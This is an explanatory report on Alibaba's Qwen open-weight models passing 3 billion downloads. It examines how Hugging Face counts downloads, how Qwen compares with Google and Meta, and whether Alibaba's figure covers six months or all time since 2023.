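# Alibaba's Qwen models pass 3 billion downloads, ahead of Meta and Google (August 2026)

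## Open-weight models, the Hugging Face Hub and Alibaba's announcement

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. Alibaba lets anyone download many of these models for free and run them on their own machines. In August 2026 the company announced that downloads had passed 3 billion, which would put Qwen far ahead of the models that Google and Meta release in the same way.

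Bloomberg made the announcement public on 15 August, when Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported on a statement that Alibaba had emailed. Alibaba said that its Qwen models had reached 3 billion downloads, that it had released more than 460 of them, and that other developers had made more than 300,000 models from them. Rai also cited a report published the day before by Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing AI models. For January to July 2026, Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads of Google's models on its site and 227 million of Meta's. Its count for Qwen was 2.045 billion, a figure that *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, from The Next Web, compared with Alibaba's claim.

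Qwen comes first on either number, but sources disagree about the period the 3 billion downloads cover. Rai said it was the past six months, while *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article on the website of CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, gives 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. Hugging Face found about half as many models built on Qwen as Alibaba did.

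### Open weights, paid services and open source

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. To use the model, a much smaller program loads the weights and calculates an output from what the user typed.

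An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with the files can run the model on their own hardware, modify it, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it or goes out of business.

Alibaba's largest current model, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters and cannot be downloaded. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company launched it on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights to itself. Developers use it through an API, which lets their software send text to Alibaba's servers and get an answer back. They pay $1.50 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they send and $4.50 per million they receive. However popular Qwen4-Max becomes, it will add nothing to Qwen's download count. The closed models on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses don't add to download counts either, so a ranking by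 downloads compares Alibaba with Google and Meta but shows little about two of the strongest developers in the field.

Newspapers, and Alibaba itself, often call open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI, under which developers must also share their code and detailed information about the training data, though not necessarily the data itself. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, by the Open Source Initiative, argues that somebody who has only the weights can adapt a model to a new task but cannot fully audit it, because the developer has disclosed too little about how it was made. The first developer's choices then become defaults for everybody who builds on the model.

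A developer can release weights under a permissive licence, which lets people change, redistribute and sell them with few conditions, and still keep the training data secret. Qwen's models are open-weight rather than open-source in the strict sense, as are many others. Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with available, disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2022 to 39% in 2025. That was also the first year in which open-weight models were downloaded more than strictly open-source ones.

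### One model from release to laptop

On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open-weight model of its newest generation. The name indicates that the model has 35 billion parameters, of which roughly 3 billion are active at a time. Its licence is Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence that allows commercial use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

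"Active" refers to the part of the model that processes a given token. Qwen4-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of it is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, each token uses 8 of the 256 experts, plus one that every token shares. This greatly reduces calculation but saves much less memory, because the next token may need any of the other experts and the computer has to keep them all readily available.

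Alibaba put Qwen4-35B-A3B on Hugging Face and on its own site. Each entry on these sites is a repository, in effect a folder with the files of one model, or one version of a model, and a page describing it. Qwen4-35B-A3B had more than one repository almost from the start because Alibaba also uploaded a copy at lower numerical precision, which Qwen's page on Hugging Face lists separately.

That copy is quantised. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 35 billion parameters take up about 70 gigabytes, more than almost any laptop can hold in memory. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits, as Alibaba did for its second copy, reduces this to 35 gigabytes. Rounding to 4 bits reduces it to about 17.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

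Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise its discharge letters. It downloads Qwen4-35B-A3B and fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training for a short while on a few thousand of the hospital's own letters and summaries. The resulting model has the same size and design as Alibaba's but slightly different parameters. Qwen4-35B-A3B is the base model, and the hospital's version is a derivative model. If the hospital shares the derivative model, that model gets its own repository.

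A hobbyist then rounds the hospital model's weights to 4 bits and saves the result as GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. This second derivative is two steps away from Alibaba's original. Finally, a doctor downloads the GGUF file to a laptop and opens it in Ollama or llama.cpp, two of the programs that TechNode lists as supporting Alibaba's model.

Whether the laptop can run the model depends mainly on its memory. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) reported in the headline of *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！* (2026) that the model runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes. The 35 billion main parameters fit into that at 4 bits each. But Faisal mentions about 20.5 billion further parameters for n-gram embeddings, a kind of look-up table for short runs of tokens, which would need about another 10 gigabytes at the same precision. Some of the model is then presumably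 held in the computer's ordinary memory.

The doctor is running a Qwen model in any reasonable sense, but downloaded nothing from Alibaba's own page. The hospital's fine-tuned model and the hobbyist's conversion each add one to the number of models built on Qwen, although fine-tuning may take weeks of preparation and a conversion can take an afternoon.

The hospital is a made-up example, but the hobbyist has many real counterparts. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of organisations that compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' base models for the people who run them. One of the largest is Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised models and versions ready for fine-tuning. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth third among all sources of derivative models, behind Qwen and Google.

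### The Hub and ModelScope

Anyone with an account can publish models, datasets and small browser applications on Hugging Face's site, the Hugging Face Hub (the Hub). In its spring report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face (2026) said that it had 13 million users in 2025 and that more than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts.

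The number of public model repositories on the Hub rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and July 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) that draws on the August report. By December there were more than 3 million, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) about Hugging Face's autumn report. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the Hub's new repositories of all kinds.

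ModelScope is Alibaba's own site for sharing models, and its users are mainly in China. Alibaba publishes Qwen models on both ModelScope and Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's count excludes some downloads, and a company total that includes ModelScope should be higher. For the ModelScope part of such a total, Alibaba is counting downloads of its own models on its own site. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the popularity of open models, but it has less obvious reason to favor any one company's models.

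### Qwen since 2023

Alibaba first released Qwen weights in 2023. It was the first major Chinese technology company to release a model's weights, according to *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight models at the time. Alibaba went on to release Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 in 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025.

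In January 2025 a smaller Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1, an open-weight model that drew attention around the world, and much of the Chinese industry shifted toward open releases. According to Hugging Face's spring report, Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, published nothing on the Hub in 2024 and more than 100 repositories in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold.

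Alibaba was already committed to open weights. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, by the middle of 2025 it was also putting more effort into building the engineering systems and interfaces that make a model easy to adopt. With so many capable models available, a good test score was no longer enough to attract developers.

Xinhua reported that Qwen had overtaken Llama in cumulative downloads on the Hub by October 2025, and in January 2026 the Qwen team put its total there at 700 million. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in the same month as the 3 billion announcement. The model received more than 13,000 likes on the Hub in its first month, which ifeng reports as the fastest rise in popularity of any model on the site. Likes are even weaker evidence of use than downloads, but they suggest that a person was paying attention.

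Alibaba then released Qwen4-Max, currently its best model, as a paid service with closed weights. Eighteen days later it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model with the same architecture, for free. The Qwen team has said that more open models of this generation will follow.

### Why companies and governments watch the count

Alibaba makes no money when someone downloads an open-weight model, but according to Rai, the download count gives some idea of which models developers are choosing to build on. As more developers use Qwen, they create more derivative models, and that wider selection can attract other developers. Alibaba also sells Qwen to businesses through its cloud platform, so developers who start with a free model may later become paying customers.

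Governments now treat the download count as a measure of who is ahead in the contest between the United States and China. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, partly to hold back Chinese AI, so a Chinese model family with the most downloads looks like evidence that the restrictions have failed. Chinese state media read it that way. In *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, published in the state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) wrote that Chinese models were becoming indispensable to developers abroad, and cited a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime who said adoption was speeding up despite the controls. Zhang also attributed the figure of 3 billion to Hugging Face, which had counted about two-thirds of that.

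Other countries have a more practical concern. Hugging Face's spring report ties open models to sovereignty because a government can fine-tune one on local data, under its own laws, and run it on hardware inside its borders. Access to a foreign company's service can be cut off. In the summer of 2026, as Rai mentions, export controls briefly blocked overseas access to Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. A government that has already downloaded an open model can keep running it on its own servers. South Korea has gone further and named five domestic groups, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to produce competitive Korean models.

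This argument is a reason not to treat downloads as Chinese power, at least in the crude sense. An open-weight model appeals to a foreign ministry because Alibaba cannot switch it off or raise its price. Alibaba also earns nothing from it directly. Any remaining influence is the kind that worries the Open Source Initiative, where Alibaba's training choices become other people's defaults. That influence could matter a good deal, but it depends on what people do with the files after downloading them. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face warns that its counts miss use through APIs, private deployments and copies from other sites.

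Researchers therefore look at other evidence as well. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, combines Hub downloads with counts of derivative models, test performance, and each model's share of the market for inference (running models for customers). Release records and licences show what Alibaba has given away and on what terms, and its financial filings help show whether doing so is profitable. Usage data, measured in tokens, reflects what people do with a model more closely than downloads do, but it is available only for services that publish it. Controlled experiments can test whether a trait of Qwen persists in models built from it, which download counts cannot show.

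## How Hugging Face counts downloads, and its 2026 figures for Qwen, Google and Meta

Hugging Face counts a download when its servers receive a request for a particular small file in a model's repository. The request may come from a person who has just chosen the model, or from a program that has already loaded it many times that week. How well Qwen's 2.045 billion downloads measure its popularity therefore depends on the counting rules.

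### What adds one to the count

Developers usually split a large model's weights into files of a few gigabytes each and add small files that hold settings and vocabulary. If Hugging Face counted every file, a model in thirty pieces would look thirty times as popular as the same model in one piece, so it counts only requests for what it calls query files. According to its documentation page *Models Download Stats*, the usual query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's design. Software has to read this file before it can use the weights.

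Suppose a program loads a Qwen model through Transformers, Hugging Face's own library for running models:

1. The library requests config.json, and the server adds one to the repository's count.
2. The library requests the weights and the remaining files. None of these requests count.
3. It saves all the files in a cache, a folder on the machine's disk.
4. When the program starts again, the library normally sends a short request, known as a HEAD request, to find out whether config.json has changed. If it hasn't, the library loads the cached copy.

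Hugging Face counts HEAD requests as well as full ones, so step 4 adds another download even though it transfers no part of the model. A cache saves a lot of traffic, but it lowers the count only if the developer turns these checks off, for example by setting the library to work offline.

Hugging Face counts GGUF files, the format for personal computers, differently. Each file normally contains a complete model, so every file counts as a download. Taking only the 4-bit version from a repository adds one download, but copying the whole repository, with perhaps twenty versions at different precisions, adds twenty. Hugging Face accepts this double counting because most people take a single file. Very large GGUF models are often split into several files, and under this rule each would count.

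The rules can also miss downloads. In the Hugging Face forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer complained that people were downloading a custom model but its download count wasn't rising. The repository contained no query file. After the developer added a dummy config.yaml, the counter began to register requests for that file. This problem mostly affects unusual models. Qwen, Gemma (Google's open-weight family) and Llama all come in standard formats with the expected files.

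Repeated downloads affect the figures more. For datasets, Hugging Face counts all requests from one internet address within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Hugging Face describes no such window for models. Its *Publisher Analytics*, the documentation for organisations tracking their own repositories, confirms that download figures are not deduplicated by user.

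Hugging Face's own machines once added to the count. In the forum thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, an early user, jodiak, reported 11 downloads of a private model they had uploaded but never used. Hugging Face replied that its hosted service, which let visitors try a model on its page, loaded the model like any other program and so raised the count. It promised to look into excluding those loads.

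### One pipeline and one bank

A small software company might build a product on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest Qwen models. Whenever a programmer changes the code, an automated pipeline rents four fresh cloud machines, installs the product on each and checks that it still works. Each machine starts with an empty cache and requests config.json, which counts as a download. With 150 changes a day, the pipeline adds 600 downloads a day, or 18,000 in thirty days, even if the company has no customers yet. Keeping the machines and their caches would avoid most of the traffic, but the count would rise just as fast because HEAD requests also count as downloads.

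A bank with 50,000 employees might run a larger Qwen model in its own data centre. An engineer downloads the model once, and the bank's security staff inspect it and copy it from internal storage to 200 servers. The bank adds only one download to the count, even if employees use the model every day for two years.

Both cases are made up, and many large companies are less tidy than this bank. But under the counting rules, the pipeline could register 18,000 times as many downloads as the bank.

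The Hub keeps two main download figures for each model, one for the past thirty days, which is shown on the model's page, and one for the time since the repository began. The bank's download drops out of the thirty-day figure after a month, even though its employees still use the model, while the pipeline accounts for 18,000 downloads in that figure for as long as it runs. The thirty-day figure therefore favours models that software loads repeatedly, and the all-time figure also favours old ones.

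To get a total for January to July, one can add up daily counts or subtract the all-time count at the start from the one at the end. The two methods should agree, but in another forum post, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a developer who saved one reading per model per day reported that the all-time count sometimes fell overnight. This would happen if Hugging Face revises past counts. The Hub also occasionally records delayed downloads on a single day, according to notes from Model Pulse, a daily history of the Hub's statistics, quoted in The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026). These irregularities can distort a daily chart, but they would have to be enormous to matter for a lead of 1.6 billion downloads over seven months.

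### The Summer 2026 totals

On 14 August Hugging Face (2026) announced *State of Open Models*, subtitled "Summer 2026 Observations", a report on activity across the Hub's public repositories. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) gives the report's period as January through August. That presumably means up to the start of August, since the report came out mid-month, and eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) describes the company totals as covering the first seven months of the year.

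| | Downloads, January to July 2026 | Average per day | Qwen's total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.045 billion | 9.6 million | 1 |
| Google | 418 million | 2.0 million | 4.9 |
| Meta | 227 million | 1.1 million | 9.0 |

Qwen had more than three times as many downloads as Google and Meta combined. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* puts Qwen's total at about 55 times that of Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, which works out to roughly 37 million downloads for Moonshot.

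Qwen models are downloaded nine or ten million times a day, or more than a hundred times a second. It seems unlikely that so many people are choosing a Qwen model each day, even with 13 million registered users on Hugging Face. Software must account for a large share of the downloads, probably more than half.

### A small model with 1.55 billion downloads

People and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a single model far less famous than Qwen, about 1.55 billion times in the same seven months, according to The AI Wire. That is three-quarters of the whole Qwen family's total and well over twice Google and Meta's combined total.

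all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is an embedding model, so it can't hold a conversation. It turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A search program can convert a company's documents into these lists once, convert each question as it arrives, and return the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. The model has about 23 million parameters, takes up less than 100 megabytes and runs on almost any computer. Developers have been putting it into software for years, often as the default choice, so many programs load it every time they start. Its download count doesn't mean that the researchers who made it have three-quarters of Alibaba's influence on AI.

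A few such models account for much of the Hub's traffic. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* uses a July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 led with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total. The top ten models accounted for 24.8% and the top hundred for 53.4%. These figures must cover about a month, since All-MiniLM-L6-v2's seven-month total is six times as large.

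Downloads are even more unevenly distributed across the whole Hub. About 44,000 public model repositories, or 1.5% of the total, account for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads each.

Friedman's percentages also allow a rough estimate of Qwen's share of the Hub's downloads. If 255.4 million is 9.1%, the 3,000 models had about 2.8 billion downloads in a month. Qwen's average of 289 million per thirty days over the seven months is about a tenth of that. MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026*, a company blog post that covers only the 1,000 most-downloaded models, puts Qwen's share at 18.5%. Because the samples and dates differ, the estimate can't be much more precise than between a tenth and a fifth. Qwen is the leading family by a wide margin, but most downloads from the Hub are of other models.

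*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a blog post from late 2025, assumes that heavily downloaded models are the ones in use in the real world. That seems partly right, since All-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, is used in a great many places. But downloads also depend on how often each of those places restarts its software, and a reader comparing two developers can't separate wide use from frequent restarts.

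### Which sizes, and which Qwen models

Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models above 100 billion account for 1%. These percentages cover only repositories that declare a parameter count, as theCUBE Research and 华尔街见闻 point out. They also include the Hub's early years, when nearly every model was small. Downloads from 2026 alone are a better guide to current use, and models above 70 billion parameters still made up only 3% of them.

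The models that make the news are very large. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest new open model from a Chinese developer had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Very few people have the hardware to run such a model, and those who do can serve thousands of users from one copy. Moonshot publishes almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, while Qwen has models of nearly every size, which explains much of why Qwen has 55 times as many downloads.

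The same figures imply that most of Qwen's downloads were of smaller models. At Friedman's rate, the most-downloaded models had roughly 20 billion downloads over the seven months. Models above 70 billion parameters, from all developers, made up 3% of that, or about 600 million. Even if all of those had been Qwen's, some 1.4 billion of its 2.045 billion downloads would have come from smaller models. The smaller models' true share is surely much higher, because other developers' models account for some of the 600 million.

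Most of Qwen's downloads most likely came from the smaller Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, released in 2024 and 2025, which developers have had time to build into their software. New releases don't account for the total. No model published in 2026 reached the top 25 by downloads, and thirteen of the 25 date from 2022, before Qwen existed. Qwen3.8-27B, which set a record for likes, came out in August, after the count ended in July.

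Downloads are also spread unevenly across Alibaba's 460-odd releases. MoClaw counted 399.4 million downloads for the Qwen models among the Hub's 1,000 most popular. That is more than the entire family's monthly average, although MoClaw's snapshot may come from a busier month than most. A limited group of popular models evidently accounts for nearly all the downloads.

### What counts as Google's and Meta's

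Google and Meta both published widely used models long before Gemma and Llama. Google's BERT, from 2018, and Meta's RoBERTa, from 2019, analyse text rather than write it, and developers still use them to sort messages, recognise names and run searches. The Hub lists these models under separate accounts, google-bert and FacebookAI, so a total for the companies' main accounts alone would leave out some of their most heavily used models.

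Press coverage of the 418 million and 227 million figures doesn't list the accounts behind them, but the figures can be checked against other counts. The Stochastic Parrot, a site with articles written by AI models, used the Model Pulse data to credit each download to the developer of the root model, the one at the start of a chain of derivatives. It credited Google with 199 million downloads in September 2026 for models other than language models, while Hugging Face's total for Google comes to only 59 million per thirty days.

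Hugging Face's 418 million probably leaves out most of Google's older models. The gap is more than threefold, and BERT is the most likely explanation, although September falls outside Hugging Face's period and some of the 199 million belongs to models that other people fine-tuned from Google's.

A machine-written site is not an ideal source, but one of its figures can be compared with one reported by a person. For the same month, it listed 258 million downloads for nreimers, the account that hosts the model from which all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained. Friedman's July figure for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 itself was 255.4 million.

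The evidence for Meta is weaker. When Hugging Face counts derivative models, it distinguishes Llama from Meta's models as a whole, so "Meta" means more than Llama in at least that part of its report. But its download total for Meta is only 32 million per thirty days, while The Stochastic Parrot credited Meta with 40.8 million in September for language models alone. If Hugging Face's total included RoBERTa, it would leave surprisingly little for Llama, so RoBERTa is more likely to be missing.

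Qwen's total seems to count downloads from Alibaba's repositories but not from other people's copies. The Stochastic Parrot's percentages imply about 450 million downloads for Qwen language models in September, of which 38% went to copies and derivatives on other accounts. Without those, about 280 million remain, close to Hugging Face's monthly average of 289 million. If so, the 2.045 billion doesn't include the download by the doctor in the earlier example, who has the GGUF file on a laptop.

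When all downloads are credited to the root model, Qwen has roughly twice as many as Google, compared with almost five times as many in Hugging Face's totals. Qwen's 450 million is about 2.3 times the 199 million for Google's models other than language models. Including Gemma would narrow that lead, while including Qwen's embedding models would widen it.

Qwen's lead over Meta is more certain. By The Stochastic Parrot's figures, Qwen's language models were downloaded about eleven times as often as Meta's, a slightly larger ratio than in Hugging Face's figures. In the ranking of other models, BAAI, a Chinese research institute, came third with 168 million downloads. Even if Meta had been just behind in fourth, its downloads across all types of model would have been less than half of Qwen's.

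A developer who wants to know which model family others choose for new chatbots and coding tools has good reason to leave out BERT, Google's text classifier from 2018. But headlines that call Qwen the world's most downloaded open AI model make a broader claim, so Google's older models should count.

### Whether counting alone could produce the lead

Hugging Face warns that its download counts exclude some use, such as through APIs and private deployments. These gaps affect all three companies and don't obviously favour Qwen. The counts also exclude downloads from ModelScope, which lowers Qwen's total. Google and Meta offer their weights elsewhere too, but neither has a site quite like ModelScope.

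Repeat downloads are the more serious worry. AI World, which also publishes statistics on open models, notes that the public counts include repeat downloads of a model by the same user, and refers readers to *Economies of Open Intelligence* for deduplicated figures. That study recorded 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, barely more than Hugging Face's raw count for Qwen alone over seven months. The Hub's growth since then can hardly explain all of that, so repeats must make up a very large part of the raw numbers.

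Repeat downloads don't change the ratios between model families if they inflate every family's count by the same factor. For Google's models to have as many downloaders as Qwen, the average Qwen downloader would have to make 4.9 times as many requests as the average downloader of Google's models. The equivalent figure for Meta is 9 times.

It may help to put this in terms of how many downloads are repeats:

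| If this share of the rival's downloads are repeats | Share of Qwen's needed to draw level with Google | Share of Qwen's needed to draw level with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 89% |
| 50% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

The last row is less reassuring than it may seem. The comparison with the deduplicated study makes it quite possible that 90% of downloads are repeats for everyone. Even then, a rate of 98% for Qwen would mean that its downloaders repeat themselves about five times as often, which would need a cause.

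Qwen's lead may come partly from its very small models, which suit automated tests. Easier access may also help. Alibaba lets anyone download its open models without logging in, while Meta requires users to accept Llama's terms and share contact details first. A pipeline can get past this with a stored access key, but a programmer who needs any small model for a test will often take the one without the extra step. Some people avoid Meta's form by using copies on other accounts, which would lower Meta's own total. Those copies can't explain the lead, though, because The Stochastic Parrot credits them to Meta and still finds Qwen eleven times ahead.

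Double counting of GGUF files can't explain it either. According to The AI Wire, Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. If Hugging Face's total covers only Alibaba's own repositories, it excludes nearly all of those files.

The similarity of the models weakens these explanations. Qwen, Gemma and Llama are all language models, and developers run them with much the same software, which sends the same requests whoever made the weights. Some of the difference in small models and access also reflects real popularity, since developers who choose Qwen for convenience are still choosing it. Counting probably exaggerates Qwen's lead over both companies to some degree, but it is very unlikely to have created the ninefold lead over Meta. The fivefold lead over Google is less certain, mainly because of BERT.

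AI World mentions that people sometimes download a model repeatedly to raise its count. This is easy because Hugging Face counts HEAD requests. Producing the entire gap between Qwen and Google would have taken about 89 requests a second for seven months, which a single ordinary server could send. Hugging Face would have a good chance of noticing such a steady stream from a few addresses, and spreading it over many thousands would take more effort. These figures show no sign that Alibaba or anyone else did this, but totals alone could not rule it out.

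Hugging Face sells customers on its most expensive plan an add-on that exports anonymised logs of individual requests and counts unique downloaders. If Alibaba bought the add-on, it could announce how many unique downloaders Qwen has.

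## What Alibaba's figure of 3 billion covers

Alibaba's figure of 3 billion is nearly 1 billion more than Hugging Face counted for Qwen from January to July 2026. If Qwen reached 3 billion in six months, as Bloomberg reported, a very large number of downloads must have come from other sites. If the figure goes back to the first Qwen release in 2023, downloads from before 2026 could account for almost all of the difference. Alibaba's wording and simple arithmetic both suggest that the figure is an all-time total.

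### Alibaba's statements

Alibaba published the figure in Chinese the night before Bloomberg's article of 15 August, where most English-speaking readers first saw it. The full text of Alibaba's announcement, which is mainly about the release of Qwen3.8-27B, is in 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8 Qwen的全球下载总量超30亿次* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Near the end, Alibaba gives the three numbers that Bloomberg later reported and describes the 3 billion as total global downloads (全球下载总量). It doesn't mention six months or any other period. The other two numbers, for released and derivative models, are running totals, so the download figure is probably one too.

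华尔街见闻's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次* gives the same three numbers as Alibaba's announcement. It attributes them to "public data", which makes them sound like an outside measurement, but it names no dataset.

Alibaba repeated the figure on 20 August, alongside its quarterly results. Alibaba (2026) wrote that Qwen had "to date" been "downloaded more than 3 billion times globally", which suggests a cumulative total rather than a six-month count. Alibaba did not name the platforms, give a starting date or explain what it counts as a download in either statement.

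Alibaba was more specific in January. On January 13, Xinhua reported the Qwen team's figure of 700 million downloads on Hugging Face. Alibaba's results for the December quarter, republished on Alibaba Cloud's website, described Qwen as "surpassing one billion cumulative downloads on Hugging Face as of January 21, 2026". The cumulative total was 300 million when Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025, according to *阿里千问下载量跃居全球第一，超越谷歌和Meta* (2026) by 羊城派, a Guangzhou newspaper group's news app.

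The two January figures are inconsistent. MEXC's *Qwen tops global AI rankings with 700 million users* (2026), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, had already reported the 700 million figure on 12 January, though its headline called the downloads users. Reaching 1 billion by 21 January would have taken about 33 million downloads a day, more than three times Qwen's average on the Hub in 2026.

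More likely, the 700 million was out of date or left out some models. In December 2025 AI World reported that the smaller Qwen2.5 models alone had been downloaded more than 750 million times that year, not counting downloads made more than a year after a model's release. One billion is therefore the better starting point for an estimate, though it may be a little low.

### Three billion in six months

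Rai wrote that Alibaba's open-weight models had accumulated more than 3 billion downloads "in the past six months", but did not attribute that sentence to Alibaba. In the next sentence, Rai cited the company's emailed statement for the figures of 460 models and 300,000 derivatives. Without the email, it's impossible to tell where the six-month period came from. Alibaba may have specified it, or it may have come from a misreading of Hugging Face's report, which covered seven months and came out on the same day as Alibaba's announcement.

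Later articles that repeat the six-month period add little evidence for it. *阿里Qwen开源模型半年下载量突破30亿次，登顶全球首位* (钟, 2026) presents the period as part of an official Alibaba announcement. But it lists the rivals Qwen passed as Meta, Alphabet and domestic peers, the same ones in the same order as Bloomberg's opening sentence, so Bloomberg was probably the source. 羊城派 attributes the six months to reports in other media.

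Three billion downloads in six months is 500 million a month. The Hub recorded about 292 million a month from January to July, or 1.75 billion in six months, so the remaining 1.25 billion would have had to come from other platforms.

The gap would be smaller if Hub downloads were concentrated in the later months. A very generous estimate for the six months is everything Hugging Face counted in seven, plus two more weeks in August at the same pace. Even then, other platforms would have had to supply more than 800 million downloads.

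Most of that would presumably have come from ModelScope, since Qwen directs developers to the Hub and ModelScope on its GitHub page. ModelScope could conceivably be this busy. China has many developers, and ModelScope might record more downloads than the Hub would for the same activity, for example by counting each file as a download.

On the other hand, the Qwen team tells developers that most software for running language models can download the files from the Hub automatically, given only the model's name. ModelScope would need many similar automatic downloads to reach 70% of the Hub's total. Alibaba doesn't seem to have published a download total for ModelScope, so outsiders can't check whether it reaches that level.

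The six-month version also implies an all-time total much higher than the one Alibaba gave. Qwen had passed 1 billion downloads on the Hub by 21 January. At the Hub's average pace, it would have gained about 230 million more by mid-February. Another 3 billion in the following six months would bring the total above 4.2 billion. Starting from the 700 million figure instead would still give about 4 billion.

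Twice in one week, Alibaba gave the total as more than 3 billion while advertising Qwen's popularity. If the total had been 4.2 billion, it would surely have used that figure. This seems a better reason to reject the six-month version than any guess about ModelScope's traffic.

### Three billion since 2023

If 3 billion is an all-time total, far fewer of the downloads need to have come from other sites. At the Hub's average of 9.6 million downloads a day, Qwen would have gained about 1.98 billion in the 205 days from 21 January to 14 August. Added to the 1 billion in January, that makes 2.98 billion on the Hub alone. At the same pace, Qwen would have reached 3 billion on 16 August, two days after Alibaba's announcement.

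This inference combines figures from Alibaba and Hugging Face and assumes that both count the same repositories. The match may be partly luck. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a Hub figure of 2.061 billion when all repositories are included. The extra 16 million is less than two days of downloads.

Changes in the daily pace have a limited effect on the estimate, because Hugging Face counted the downloads for most of the period. The only guesswork is in how many of the seven months' downloads came before 21 January and how many more came in the first two weeks of August. If the pace in each of these stretches was between half and twice the average, the Hub total in mid-August would be between about 2.7 and 3.2 billion.

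Starting from 700 million makes a similar difference:

| Starting figure on the Hub | Estimated Hub downloads from then to 14 August | Estimated Hub total | Needed from other platforms to reach 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion on 21 January | 1.98 billion | 2.98 billion | 0.02 billion |
| 700 million on 12 January | 2.06 billion | 2.76 billion | 0.24 billion |

If the lower January figure is correct, other platforms would have had to supply 240 million downloads since 2023. ModelScope could plausibly have supplied that many, so an all-time total of 3 billion is compatible with either January figure.

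If the 3 billion is an all-time total, Bloomberg's version is wrong but plausible, because Qwen's downloads have grown so quickly. The Hub's figure for an average six months of 2026 is 1.75 billion, which would be more than half of Alibaba's claimed total since 2023.

### Whether the total includes ModelScope

Several outlets that compared Alibaba's figure with Hugging Face's attributed the difference to the platforms each count covers. An article on CCPIT's website, first published in China Daily, says Hugging Face's count differs from the cumulative 3 billion because it excludes sites such as ModelScope. eWeek gives the same explanation. It cites Bloomberg's report of the emailed statement but omits the six-month period.

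Darth Sahara also mentions ModelScope, and describes Alibaba's number as about a third higher than Hugging Face's. It is 47% higher, which makes Hugging Face's about a third lower than Alibaba's. None of these three articles mentions that the difference might come from the periods the counts cover. Hugging Face's count starts in January 2026, and Alibaba's presumably starts in 2023.

If Qwen had 1 billion Hub downloads in January, the earlier downloads account for nearly the whole gap and leave only about 20 million for ModelScope, Alibaba's own site. ModelScope must have had more Qwen downloads than that in three years. So either Alibaba's figure covers only the Hub, or it includes ModelScope and the true total is well above 3 billion. The second is possible because Alibaba said "more than" 3 billion, and companies often report round numbers.

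In January, Alibaba specified downloads "on Hugging Face", but by August it was writing "globally". This change is weak evidence that Alibaba had added other platforms to its count, because the company may simply have preferred a more impressive word.

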